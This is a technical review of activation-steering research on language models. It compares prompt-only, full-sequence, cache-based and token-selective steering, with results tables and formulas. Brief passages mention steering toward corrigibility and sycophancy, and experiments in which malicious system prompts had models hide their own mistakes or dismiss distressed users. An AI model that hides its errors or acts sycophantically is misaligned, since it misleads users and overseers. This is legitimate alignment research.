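At every steering strength, the researcher should let the model write freely and record both control (how often the behaviour appears) and capability (how well the model still does everything else). Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each position. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly plot gains on the target task against perplexity, and also track accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If one curve lies above the other throughout, that position is better for this direction and model. If the curves cross, the better position depends on how much loss of capability is acceptable.

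*Steer Like the LLM* gives an example of such a crossing. It compared methods for giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct traits such as sycophancy, using a judge's scores out of 100. At a coherence of 80, a difference-of-means vector on response tokens scored 74.8 for the trait, and a trained vector on question and response tokens scored 69.5. At the higher coherence that ordinary prompting achieved, the order reversed: the difference-of-means vector scored 34.8 and the trained vector scored 51.8. Someone who tested at only one of these levels would have seen a clear winner and missed the reversal.

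Those two methods differ in their vectors as well as their positions, so the reversal can't be attributed to position. *Steer Like the LLM* also compared positions more directly, using the same kinds of vector to steer either the response alone or the question and response together. For each option, it found the steering strength that brought coherence to the target level, then compared the traits. It found no substantial difference between the two options across three models.

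## Is steering the prompt enough, or must every generated token be steered?

In 2023, Activation Addition edited a few prompt positions, while CAA edited every position after the prompt. Continuous steering like CAA's became common practice, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is often unnecessary. For many behaviours, editing one to four prompt positions keeps much of the control and does less damage. This works less well when the prompt is long and the model is small, or when the prompt asks for the opposite of the steered behaviour.

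### The two early defaults

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They take a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", pad the shorter one so both have the same number of tokens, and record the model's activations on each at one layer. They subtract one set of activations from the other at each token position, multiply the differences by a strength, and add them to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at a chosen position. The method therefore edits as many positions as the longer prompt has tokens, which is very few for a one-word pair.

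Steering a few token positions was enough to change the topic of GPT-2-XL's output. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of its continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the same method lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a perplexity-based measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) criticised Activation Addition for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) instead averages the difference over hundreds of prompt pairs, and the case for steering so many positions depends on this averaging. The difference between two short prompts owes much to their particular wording, while an average over hundreds of pairs mostly keeps the behaviour they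 share. There is then little reason to expect the vector to work especially well at any one position, and steering everywhere acts as a general push towards one kind of output.

This is a reason not to single out one position, but it doesn't show that every position needs steering. In Llama 2 13B Chat, CAA raised the average probability of corrigible answers, which accept correction or modification by people, from 0.57 to 0.83. At the same strength, the sycophancy vector did not raise the probability of sycophantic answers, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

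Panickssery and colleagues found no significant loss on MMLU, but they turned its questions into a choice between A and B and measured the probability of the right letter. Because this requires almost no generated text, it could miss damage that builds up over a long answer. Eshraghi and colleagues found such damage when they steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity at every generated token. The perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions rose from 23.0 to 48.6, whereas a written instruction to avoid toxicity raised it only to 24.1.

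### Training a vector for the prompt alone

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for use in the prompt. Their method, PrOSV (Prompt-Only Steering Vector), adds a scaled vector αv at one layer to a few tokens at the start of the prompt, a few at the end, or both, and adds nothing during decoding. For each concept, they used 72 instructions, each paired with a response that GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept. Their language-modelling objective trains the vector to make those responses more probable. A second objective, SimPO, also uses responses without the concept and trains the vector so that the steered model favours the ones that include it.

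They learn the strength α together with the direction v, instead of searching for a strength afterwards. This lets each choice of positions have a strength of its own, which helps with the problem of unequal doses. Learning both is delicate, though, because each affects how quickly the other changes the edit. If z = αv is the vector that the method adds, one training step changes it by

Δz = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

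The first term comes from learning the strength, the second from learning the direction and the third from both together. Bao and colleagues require all three to stay at a moderate size as the model's width n grows, so that training remains stable and both parameters contribute to learning. With the Adam optimiser, the product of the two learning rates must then stay constant as n grows. They scale α's learning rate in proportion to √n and v's in proportion to 1/√n, so in a model four times as wide, α's learning rate would double and v's would halve.

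With joint training, researchers tune the training settings once for a given layer of a model, rather than for every concept. The older procedure tries up to 14 strengths for each new vector. Bao and colleagues estimate that joint training takes less compute overall after about 55 vectors.

They compared positions on ten concepts from AxBench in each of three models, training a separate vector for each choice of positions. The concepts concern content, such as references to online gambling. The table gives the overall score, from 0 to 2, with the score for the concept alone in brackets. Each score is the best from a grid of training settings, so the two scores in a cell may come from different settings.

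| Steered positions | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and generated token | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last two | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.71 (0.94) | 1.11 (1.28) |
| Last four | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
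| Last eight | 0.61 (0.85) | 0.74 (1.12) | 0.92 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
| First four and last four | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

Steering the whole prompt put more of the concept into the answers than any other choice of positions, including the full sequence. But it had the lowest overall score in all three models because the answers neglected the user's instruction. Strongly editing every token of a question probably degrades the model's representation of the question.

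The best overall choice is to steer the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. In the Gemma models, these include none of the question's words. The first two are control tokens that open the sequence and the user's turn, and the last two label the model's turn. In the invoice transcript, the same choice would edit positions 1–2 and 339–340, but not the written request or the screenshot.

Bao and colleagues suggest that steering the beginning and steering the end of the prompt have complementary strengths. Later tokens pay little attention to most of the opening tokens, so edits there do little harm but also have little influence. The last tokens come immediately before the answer, so edits there affect it strongly and can help or harm it. The evidence for this varies by model. With four steered tokens, splitting them between the beginning and the end beat putting all four at the end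 by 0.15 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.08 in Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 0.01 in Gemma-2-2B.

These prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a substantial part of each. The researchers also chose the winner from many options tried on ten concepts, so luck probably played some part. A larger test fixed the positions at two and two and used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. With the language-modelling objective and jointly trained strengths, prompt-only steering scored higher than full-sequence steering, by 0.758 to 0.736 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.859 to 0.821 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.049 to 0.919 in Qwen2.5-32B. It also scored higher in all three models with SimPO.

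The advantage is consistent but small in the Gemma models. A written instruction to include the concept was competitive with steering, scoring 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060 respectively, and in Gemma-2-9B it beat every steering method by a wide margin.

### How much ability survives

Prompt-only steering has a much larger advantage in preserving other abilities. Bao and colleagues steered models towards 50 concepts, one at a time, while they answered questions from reduced versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly when steered with vectors trained with the language-modelling objective. The last column gives the overall steering score in a separate test where the model was prompted to avoid the concept.

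| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Score when the prompt suppresses the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Written instruction | 63.8 | 93.4 | 0.125 |
| Full-sequence steering | 41.1 | 6.6 | 0.914 |
| Full-sequence, 80% strength | 51.5 | 32.7 | 0.665 |
| Full-sequence, 50% strength | 62.7 | 82.0 | 0.149 |
| Prompt-only steering | 58.4 | 78.2 | 0.707 |

Full-sequence steering left the model almost unable to do arithmetic, while prompt-only steering lowered its accuracy by about 19 percentage points. The concept appeared about equally in both sets of arithmetic answers (each method had a concept score of 1.02), so the smaller drop was not due to a failure to steer. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that steering fewer positions can do less damage for the same amount of control.

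The Gemma results are harder to interpret because prompt-only steering preserved accuracy partly by having little effect. Gemma-2-2B solved 50.5% of the arithmetic problems with prompt-only steering and 10.7% with full-sequence steering, with concept scores on those answers of 0.33 and 1.18, respectively. Gemma-2-9B shows a milder version of the same problem, with concept scores of 0.51 for prompt-only steering and 0.96 for full-sequence steering.

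An obvious alternative to prompt-only steering is to steer the full sequence at reduced strength. At half strength, Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better than with prompt-only steering on both ability tests, MMLU and arithmetic, though the differences are small compared with the variation between concepts. But its steering score fell sharply, to 0.149, when the prompt asked it to avoid the concept. Half-strength steering may still work on ordinary prompts, since the written instruction also did badly on this test despite working well otherwise. Compared with full-sequence steering at 80% strength, prompt-only steering did better on all three measures in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-9B, it did better on arithmetic and when the prompt asked the model to avoid the concept, but worse on MMLU (55.4% against 67.2%).

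Some of the lost accuracy reflects the form of the models' answers. When a model steered towards programming concepts wrote code that would have computed the right result but did not give the number, Bao and colleagues marked the answer wrong. This lowered accuracy with written instructions as well as with steering vectors.

Changes in attention may explain why full-sequence steering does more damage. In Gemma-2-2B, just above the steered layer, full-sequence steering made tokens attend heavily to the first token of the sequence and weakened attention among the words of the instruction and response. Prompt-only steering changed the pattern less. Weaker attention among words is consistent with the loss of multi-step arithmetic, where each step depends on earlier numbers, but the evidence comes from one concept and one instruction about baking a cake.

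### Long prompts and prompts that push back

Bao and colleagues also used the arithmetic problems to test whether editing four tokens still has an effect in a longer prompt. Each prompt included five worked examples and ran to about 1,000 tokens, whereas the training prompts averaged fewer than 20. The researchers scored the answers for concept, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench. Prompt-only steering scored lower overall than full-sequence steering in Gemma-2-2B (0.36 against 0.66) and Gemma-2-9B (0.49 against 0.64), but higher in Qwen2.5-32B (1.04 against 0.75).

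Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to Qwen2.5-32B's greater size and ability. This is plausible, since the gap also narrowed from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, but Qwen2.5-32B also differs in model family and chat template. A written instruction did better than either kind of steering in all three models, so a long prompt does not in itself prevent early control. An agent's context quickly grows well beyond 1,000 tokens, and this test does not show whether four edits would still work at that length.

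In the other stress test, GPT-4o mini rewrote each instruction so that it also told the model to avoid the concept being steered toward. For example, a request for places to visit in November also told the model not to mention nighttime. Full-sequence steering at its trained strength resisted these prompts best in every model. With the language-modelling objective, it scored 0.590, 0.791 and 0.914, in order of model size, while prompt-only steering scored 0.427, 0.582 and 0.707. Scores for written instructions to include the concept fell to 0.125 or below.

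One likely explanation is that, with prompt-only steering, the model reads both the steered positions and the suppressing instruction from the cache as it generates each later token, so the instruction can weaken the steering. Continuous steering adds its vector again at every new token, after the model has read the instruction. This may be worth some loss of ability if the behaviour needs to persist when users try to suppress it. But prompt-only steering was far more resistant than a written instruction, and it preserved much more of the model's arithmetic ability than continuous steering did.

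### One or five tokens with an ordinary vector

Steering this briefly may not require training. After their attention analysis, Zhu and Zhu tested the behavioural effects of Prefix Steering with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. The one-token version edits only the final prompt position. The five-token version also edits the first four generated tokens, so it isn't strictly prompt-only. They compared both with "full steering", which starts at the final prompt position and continues until the answer ends. Unlike Bao and colleagues' full-sequence steering, it does not edit earlier prompt tokens.

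Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three tasks, they steered the models toward safe responses to harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness, and measured ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the other two, they steered toward a particular format for the final answer to a mathematics problem and measured ability by mathematical accuracy. Besides adding the steering vector, they tried COAST, which rotates each activation to a set angle from the steering direction without changing the activation's length.

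For each model and task, 50 examples were used to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability. Steering only a few tokens often kept much of the control that full steering achieved and preserved more ability. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one, but reduced ability somewhat. In OLMo 3 7B, steering further tokens brought only modest gains in safety and larger losses on MMLU-Pro. A stronger edit at one position could partly make up for steering fewer positions.

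In the formatting tasks, steering at the start could change the last line of the response, even though the model wrote all the reasoning in between without further steering. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and answer, and a judge accepted the result only if the last line had the requested form. One task required the answer inside a box command used in mathematical typesetting, and the other required it as plain text. Zhu and Zhu built the vector by comparing activations at the final prompt token with and without the formatting instruction, so the vector plausibly captures the instruction's effect on the model's plan for its answer.

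Full steering still achieved stronger control in some cases. Written instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a written request for plain text has to overcome that tendency, while a request for a box fits it. Steering may therefore be most useful when the model strongly tends toward a different output, though two formatting tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

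Reducing steering strength gradually was not clearly better than stopping abruptly. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu tried linear and exponential reductions. They also tried two methods that adjust the strength at each token, one based on how much steering would change the next-token probabilities and the other on how strongly the activation already expresses the concept. Some of these methods gave more control than Prefix Steering in several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

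One weakness of the comparison is that the strengths it tested were far apart. For ordinary vector addition, Zhu and Zhu tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical activation length. The best strengths for full steering and for steering a single token could easily lie between these values. Gao and colleagues found that usable strengths differ greatly between positions, so these values might suit one choice of positions better than another. For each way of applying the vector, full steering and Prefix Steering also had to use the same layer.

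Bao and colleagues argue that an ordinary vector for steering the full sequence can't simply be reused to steer only the prompt. The directions they trained for the two uses had cosine similarities below 0.25, and they expect different positions to need different directions. Zhu and Zhu's success with ordinary vectors doesn't necessarily contradict this. They measured their vectors at the final prompt token, where Prefix Steering begins and where Ye and colleagues found the most effective directions on average. Zhu and Zhu also tested broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness, which Bao and colleagues consider easier to steer than the specific content in AxBench.

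Brief steering seems well suited to behaviours the model can adopt at the outset, such as refusing or being polite. It is less clear whether one edit would be enough if the desired behaviour had to change partway through an answer. Zhu and Zhu leave longer generations and tasks that need control at several stages for future work. In Yap's agent experiment, steering only the prompt had less effect than steering every position.

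### Editing the cache after prefill

A prompt edit works largely through the key-value cache, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* edits that cache directly. The researchers used this method to make small models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts containing worked examples, one with GPT-4o's reasoning and one with only the answers. At every layer, they recorded the keys and values at the final prompt token and averaged the differences across pairs. This gives a key vector S_K and a value vector S_V for each layer, which they add to the stored entries at one position:

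K ← K + c_K·S_K

V ← V + c_V·S_V

Here c_K and c_V are separate strengths for keys and values.

An edit made after prefill would normally come too late to change the first answer token. The researchers therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. They edit the stored entries at the position just before it, then have the model process the added token. That token can attend to the edited entries, so the edit can influence the first answer token.

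A cache edit doesn't affect higher layers at its own token position, so edits made at every layer are less likely to compound.

Cache steering changed how the models answered more reliably than it improved their accuracy. Across six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, it made answers much longer. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark when the models always chose the most probable next token, but many gains were only a point or two. On GSM8K, accuracy fell in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. With random sampling, it was slightly below the unsteered score in five of the six models. The step-by-step prompt did better than cache steering in 11 of the 24 combinations.

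Two harder tests with Llama-3.1-70B gave larger gains. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 40.4% to 45.0%, the same as with the written request. On a subset of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the written request reduced it to 62.7%.

Cache steering also beat ordinary activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations, but activation steering may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers applied the activation steering vector to new tokens during decoding, which would leave the first answer token unsteered. They also tried only three strengths at a few middle layers. Comparing cache steering with activation steering at the final prompt position would better test whether editing the cache has an advantage of its own.

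Speed is a more certain benefit. On one H100 graphics processor, unsteered generation and cache steering both took about 10 milliseconds per token, while ordinary steering took about 15. Adding a vector accounts for only about 0.00003% of the model's computation per token, according to Bao and colleagues, so the delay probably comes from software intervening at every decoding step. If so, ordinary prompt-only steering would avoid it too.

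Editing a single position can convey fairly specific information about style. The researchers built five vectors, each from explanations with a different structure, and tested each vector on 20 science questions in a 360-million-parameter model. Answers followed the intended structure 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of cause and effect, and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for a stated strategy followed by its execution and 15% for deductions with labelled premises. Half of the strategy answers repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop, so a brief edit can disrupt text generated long after the edit ends. The loop suggests that the edit was too strong.

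Later work supports editing the cache but differs on which part to edit. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) added vectors only to the stored values and improved on the unsteered result in two models without making their output incoherent. Editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) scaled the stored keys or values instead of adding a vector, and found that scaling the keys worked better for instruction following.

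The difference may come from the kind of edit. Multiplying a key changes only the attention its token receives. If the scaled dot product between a query and a key is 2, making the key 10% longer raises the product to 2.2 and increases the token's unnormalised attention weight by about 22%. Scaling keys this way could help a model follow an instruction already in the prompt. Adding a vector to a value can supply information that the prompt did not contain. *Memory Inception* (2026) goes further by inserting new cache entries, computed from text, for later tokens to attend to.

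The most negative result comes from Bao and colleagues, who ran the original cache-steering software on Qwen2.5-32B with AxBench concepts. It scored 0.180 overall, against 0.919 for their trained full-sequence vector. However, they did not tune the steering strengths. They used a key strength of 0 and a value strength of 6, which had worked for several of the original models, and assumed these settings would also work for a different model and task. They also compared an untrained vector with a trained one. Untrained difference-of-means vectors do poorly on AxBench even with full-sequence steering, scoring 0.297 and 0.322 in the two Gemma models. Cache steering may be better suited to changing how a model reasons than to making it mention a particular subject.

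## If generated tokens are steered, which ones should be?

Steering that has to continue during decoding can still skip some generated tokens. Instead of stopping after a short prefix, a method can choose which tokens to steer at random, by how uncertain the model is about its next token, or by how far the current or recent activations are from the target behaviour. For models that describe images, *Steer Where It Matters* proposes reliance on the image as a further criterion, because uniform steering disturbs many tokens that need no correction.

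For toxicity and emotion, steering the tokens furthest from the target has worked best so far. Choosing tokens by uncertainty works badly for both, but has worked in mathematics.

### Random selection

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token independently with probability p. They used sparse-autoencoder directions to make text from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, or to add fear or sadness to continuations of neutral text.

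In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Emotions required steering more tokens, and steering 70% of them kept over 75% of the effect. The contrast was sharper in Gemma. When the share of steered tokens rose from 49% to 87%, the toxicity reduction grew only from 0.237 to 0.263, but the gain in the probability of fear more than doubled, from 0.108 to 0.251. Perhaps a fearful passage has to be built up from neutral text, while detoxifying a passage only requires changing a few words.

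These figures probably understate how effective sparse steering can be. Eshraghi and colleagues chose a strength for steering every token, then used it for every smaller share of tokens. When they searched for the best strength at each share, it tended to be higher for smaller shares.

They also tried making one random choice per text, steering its first 32 or 64 tokens with probability p and otherwise leaving the whole text unsteered. With a 32-token window and p = 0.9, this steered 27% of Gemma's tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 when they steered 29% of tokens at random scattered positions. With a 64-token window and p = 0.5, it steered 26% of tokens but reduced toxicity by only 0.108, presumably because about half the texts received no steering. Steering an early block can therefore work well when only a limited share of tokens is steered, as long as every text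 gets such a block.

### Steering the tokens furthest from the target

In the later *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether a better choice of tokens beats a random one. Their simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how well each activation already matches the desired behaviour. Let u be the steering direction v, with its sign reversed if the aim is to suppress v. The rule is:

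a(t) = h(t)·u

m(t) = 1 if a(t) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

CFP steers only tokens whose alignment a(t) is below a threshold τ, because steering can improve these tokens the most. The value of τ determines how many tokens CFP steers. The calculation takes one dot product per token.

CFP treats a brief dip in alignment exactly like one moment in a long drift. The second rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It borrows from proportional–integral control, which engineers use to hold quantities such as temperature near a set value:

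s(t) = (a(t) − μ) / σ

e(t) = s* − s(t)

ē(t) = (1 − β)·ē(t−1) + β·e(t), starting from ē(0) = 0

p(t) = p₀ + κₚ·e(t) + κᵢ·ē(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The first line expresses alignment as the number of standard deviations σ from its mean μ, both measured beforehand. The error e(t) is how far this score falls below a chosen level s*, and ē(t) is a running average of recent errors. CLABS steers the token with probability p(t). The numbers κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly p(t) responds to the current error and to the running average, and p₀ sets the budget.

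The experiments used κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2, β = 0.2 and s* = 0.75, which gives a memory of roughly five tokens. The table applies those settings to four invented tokens, with μ = 10, σ = 4 and p₀ = −0.3.

| Token | Alignment a(t) | s(t) | Error e(t) | Average error ē(t) | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
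| 4 | 14 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |

For token 2, the average error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.28, so the steering probability is −0.3 + 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.756. Tokens 1 and 3 have the same alignment, but CLABS is slightly more likely to steer token 3 because token 2 was far off target. For token 4, the formula gives −0.51, so its probability is 0. CFP with τ = 10 would steer only token 2.

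Memory has little effect at these settings. The average eventually adds 0.2 to the probability if the error stays at 1, but if the error alternates between 1 and −1, it adds only about 0.02 when the token is off target.

### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues compared these rules with random selection, two uncertainty rules, and a rule that steers the tokens the sparse autoencoder reconstructs most accurately. One uncertainty rule steers when the entropy of the next-token distribution is high, meaning the model spreads its probability over many candidates. The other steers when entropy has just risen. All the rules used the same direction, layer and strength. They tuned each rule to steer the same share of tokens, and did this with steering switched on because steering changes the activations that later decisions depend on. On new prompts, the share of steered tokens stayed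 within 0.04 of the target.

CFP and CLABS produced the largest change in behaviour in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, they shifted behaviour two to three times as much as random or uncertainty-based selection. The gap narrowed as budgets grew, because every rule then steers most of the same tokens. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

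The next table shows how toxicity steering affected answers to ordinary instructions. The selective rules steered half the tokens. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

| Rule | Gemma perplexity | Gemma win rate | Llama perplexity | Llama win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | 21.4 | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 43.1 |
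| Random | 30.2 | 50.1 | 27.8 | 50.6 |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 54.0 | 26.1 | 53.1 |
| Low alignment (CFP) | 24.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 57.0 |
| Feedback (CLABS) | 23.9 | 56.2 | 22.3 | 56.3 |

Random selection makes half as many edits and, as one might expect, roughly halves the rise in Gemma's perplexity, while CLABS removes about 95% of it. Every rule had a win rate above 50 in both models when it steered a fifth of the tokens, so passing 50 is a weaker result than it sounds. When the rules steered four-fifths of the tokens, only CFP and CLABS had a win rate above 50 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other judge.

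Fear was harder to combine with helpful answers. Steering every token towards fear raised Gemma's perplexity to 48.6. With half the tokens steered, CLABS kept it to 25.4, but GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer only 44.6% of the time. The rule based on accurate reconstruction did slightly better, at 47.3%, but its perplexity was 30.2. Good placement limits the damage to fluency, but a fearful tone still makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

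Most of the benefit seems to come from the current token's alignment. In a shorter test on Gemma, again with half the tokens steered, steering with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. The reduction was 0.21 with only the current error added, 0.15 with only the average error added, and 0.24 with the full rule. The difference between 0.21 and 0.24 is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.02 on each figure. CFP is therefore a reasonable choice unless the budget is very tight.

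Equal budgets can also produce edits of different sizes. After each edit, the software limited the activation's component along v to between 0 and 40. Ignoring a further correction for length, Gemma's toxicity strength of −35 would therefore remove 30 from a token with a toxic component of 30, but only 5 from a token with a component of 5. The least-aligned tokens tend to receive the largest edits, which may explain some of the advantage of choosing them.

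A rule that reacts to its own effects could in principle oscillate, steering too much and then too little. To study this, Eshraghi and colleagues assumed a linear response:

s(t+1) = φ·s(t) + (1 − φ)·b + g·m(t) + noise

Here φ is how much alignment carries over to the next token, b is alignment's resting level without steering, and g is the effect of steering one token. The paper proves that the average error converges if 0 ≤ φ − gκₚ < 1 and 0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκₚ)/β. With the experimental settings, the first condition requires g to be no larger than φ, and the upper limit in the second is at least 9, so that limit hardly matters.

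In this model, memory reduces the remaining error but doesn't remove it. With p₀ fixed, the final error is inversely proportional to 1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ). If φ = 0.6 and g = 0.3, increasing κᵢ from 0 to 0.2 raises that quantity from 0.70 to 0.76 and reduces the error by about 8%.

The proof applies only while p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move p(t) across that whole range. If alignment is roughly normally distributed with the measured spread, p(t) can fall inside the range for no more than about 38% of tokens, even before counting the memory term. The proof is useful for choosing settings, but it gives little assurance about real text.

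The experiments cover two small base models, which had no chat training, and three targets that an automatic classifier can score. Continuations were at most 128 tokens long, and answers to instructions were at most 256. A property such as "uses tools only when needed" may not show up in the alignment of a single token.

### Selective steering in larger chat models

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) applied a low-alignment rule to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. Malicious system prompts instructed the models to hide their own mistakes or dismiss distressed users, and steering pushed them back towards honesty or compassion.

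A classifier trained to separate good and bad responses by their average activations provides the threshold, its boundary c. Two methods steer a token only if its component a along the steering direction is below c. The first moves the component to a fixed target typical of good responses, and the second reflects it across the boundary by adding 2α(c − a). Suppose c = 4, α = 1 and the fixed target is 8. The first method moves tokens at 1 and 3.5 to 8, while the second moves them to 7 and 4.5 respectively.

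Both methods restored honesty and compassion about as well as uniform steering did, and they usually did less harm to performance on MMLU and two tests of conversational ability. Uniform steering also made the models repeat themselves more over several turns, and their responses became less coherent over ten-turn conversations about emotional problems.

The exception was honesty steering in Llama, where the fixed-target method reduced general ability. Tokens from ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the method treated neutral text as dishonest. The reflecting method barely moves tokens just below the threshold, which probably explains why it reduced general ability less. But it also improved honesty less on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, where it raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5%, compared with 81.2% for the fixed-target method.

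These results extend selective steering to large chat models and longer conversations. They don't isolate the effect of token choice as well as the matched-budget tests do, because the two methods also vary how far they steer each token.

### When uncertainty is a good guide

In mathematics, by contrast, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, steered only where the model's next-token entropy exceeded a threshold. The threshold for their smallest model was 1 nat, the entropy of an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. They trained a small network to rank activations by entropy, then used it to find a direction towards greater confidence for each activation.

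On 500 competition problems, steering only uncertain tokens, 1.1% of the total, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 74.2% to 76.0%. Edits of about the same size at every token gave 74.0%, and edits at the starts of reasoning steps gave 73.8%. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the apparent loss from steering every token amounts to one problem. The gain from steering uncertain tokens is better supported because on the full set of 5,000 problems, at a smaller step size, the method corrected 134 wrong answers and made 86 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 76.8%.

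Timing may explain much of the disagreement with Eshraghi and colleagues. A model's uncertainty about its next token can be measured only after the forward pass finishes, when it is too late to edit a middle layer in that pass. Their entropy rules therefore steered one position later, after the model had made the uncertain choice. Zhang and colleagues instead delete the cached keys and values at the uncertain position, edit the activation, repeat the pass for that token and choose again. They note that the model is usually confident again one position later.

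The goals of steering differ too. A solution can go wrong at a single choice, such as which angle of a triangle is the right angle, and the model may well be uncertain there, while a toxic or fearful passage can contain many words that the model predicts with confidence.

Accuracy also depended on the direction used to steer the uncertain tokens. Across three models and two benchmarks, learned directions raised average accuracy by 0.50 points, while edits of similar size at uncertain tokens lowered it by 0.22 with a fixed direction and by 0.07 with random directions.

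### Varying the strength from token to token

A method can also steer every token but by different amounts. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a gate to each steered layer. If T(h) is the activation that an existing steering method would produce, theirs, called DSAS, replaces h with:

(1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

The gate g(h) is a logistic classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation h comes from undesirable text. DSAS scales each token's edit by this probability, so a token with a gate value of 0.9 gets 90% of the edit. It does this for both prompt and generated tokens.

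The gates were trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, with activations reduced to five dimensions to limit overfitting. The sentences had no labels showing which words made them toxic, so the gates were trained on each sentence's average activation, even though they have to score single tokens when steering. If a gate can't distinguish toxic from harmless text, it gives every token a value near 0.5, which is the same as steering uniformly at about half strength.

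For a fair comparison, each method uses the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives toxicity as a percentage, with and without DSAS, for a fixed CAA vector and for LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift each component of the activation.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
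|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in every case. Leaving harmless text unsteered lets researchers use a higher overall strength before they reach the limits on damage. CAST, an earlier method that uses the input to decide whether to steer, left toxicity at 11.5%, 14.1% and 11.1%, higher than CAA with DSAS in all three models.

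In a demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model switched to computer code under plain CAA but continued the story when DSAS gated the steering. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with CAA and DSAS left out the fruit but produced a muddled passage about text files. DSAS protected the unrelated text well but did not improve the edit.

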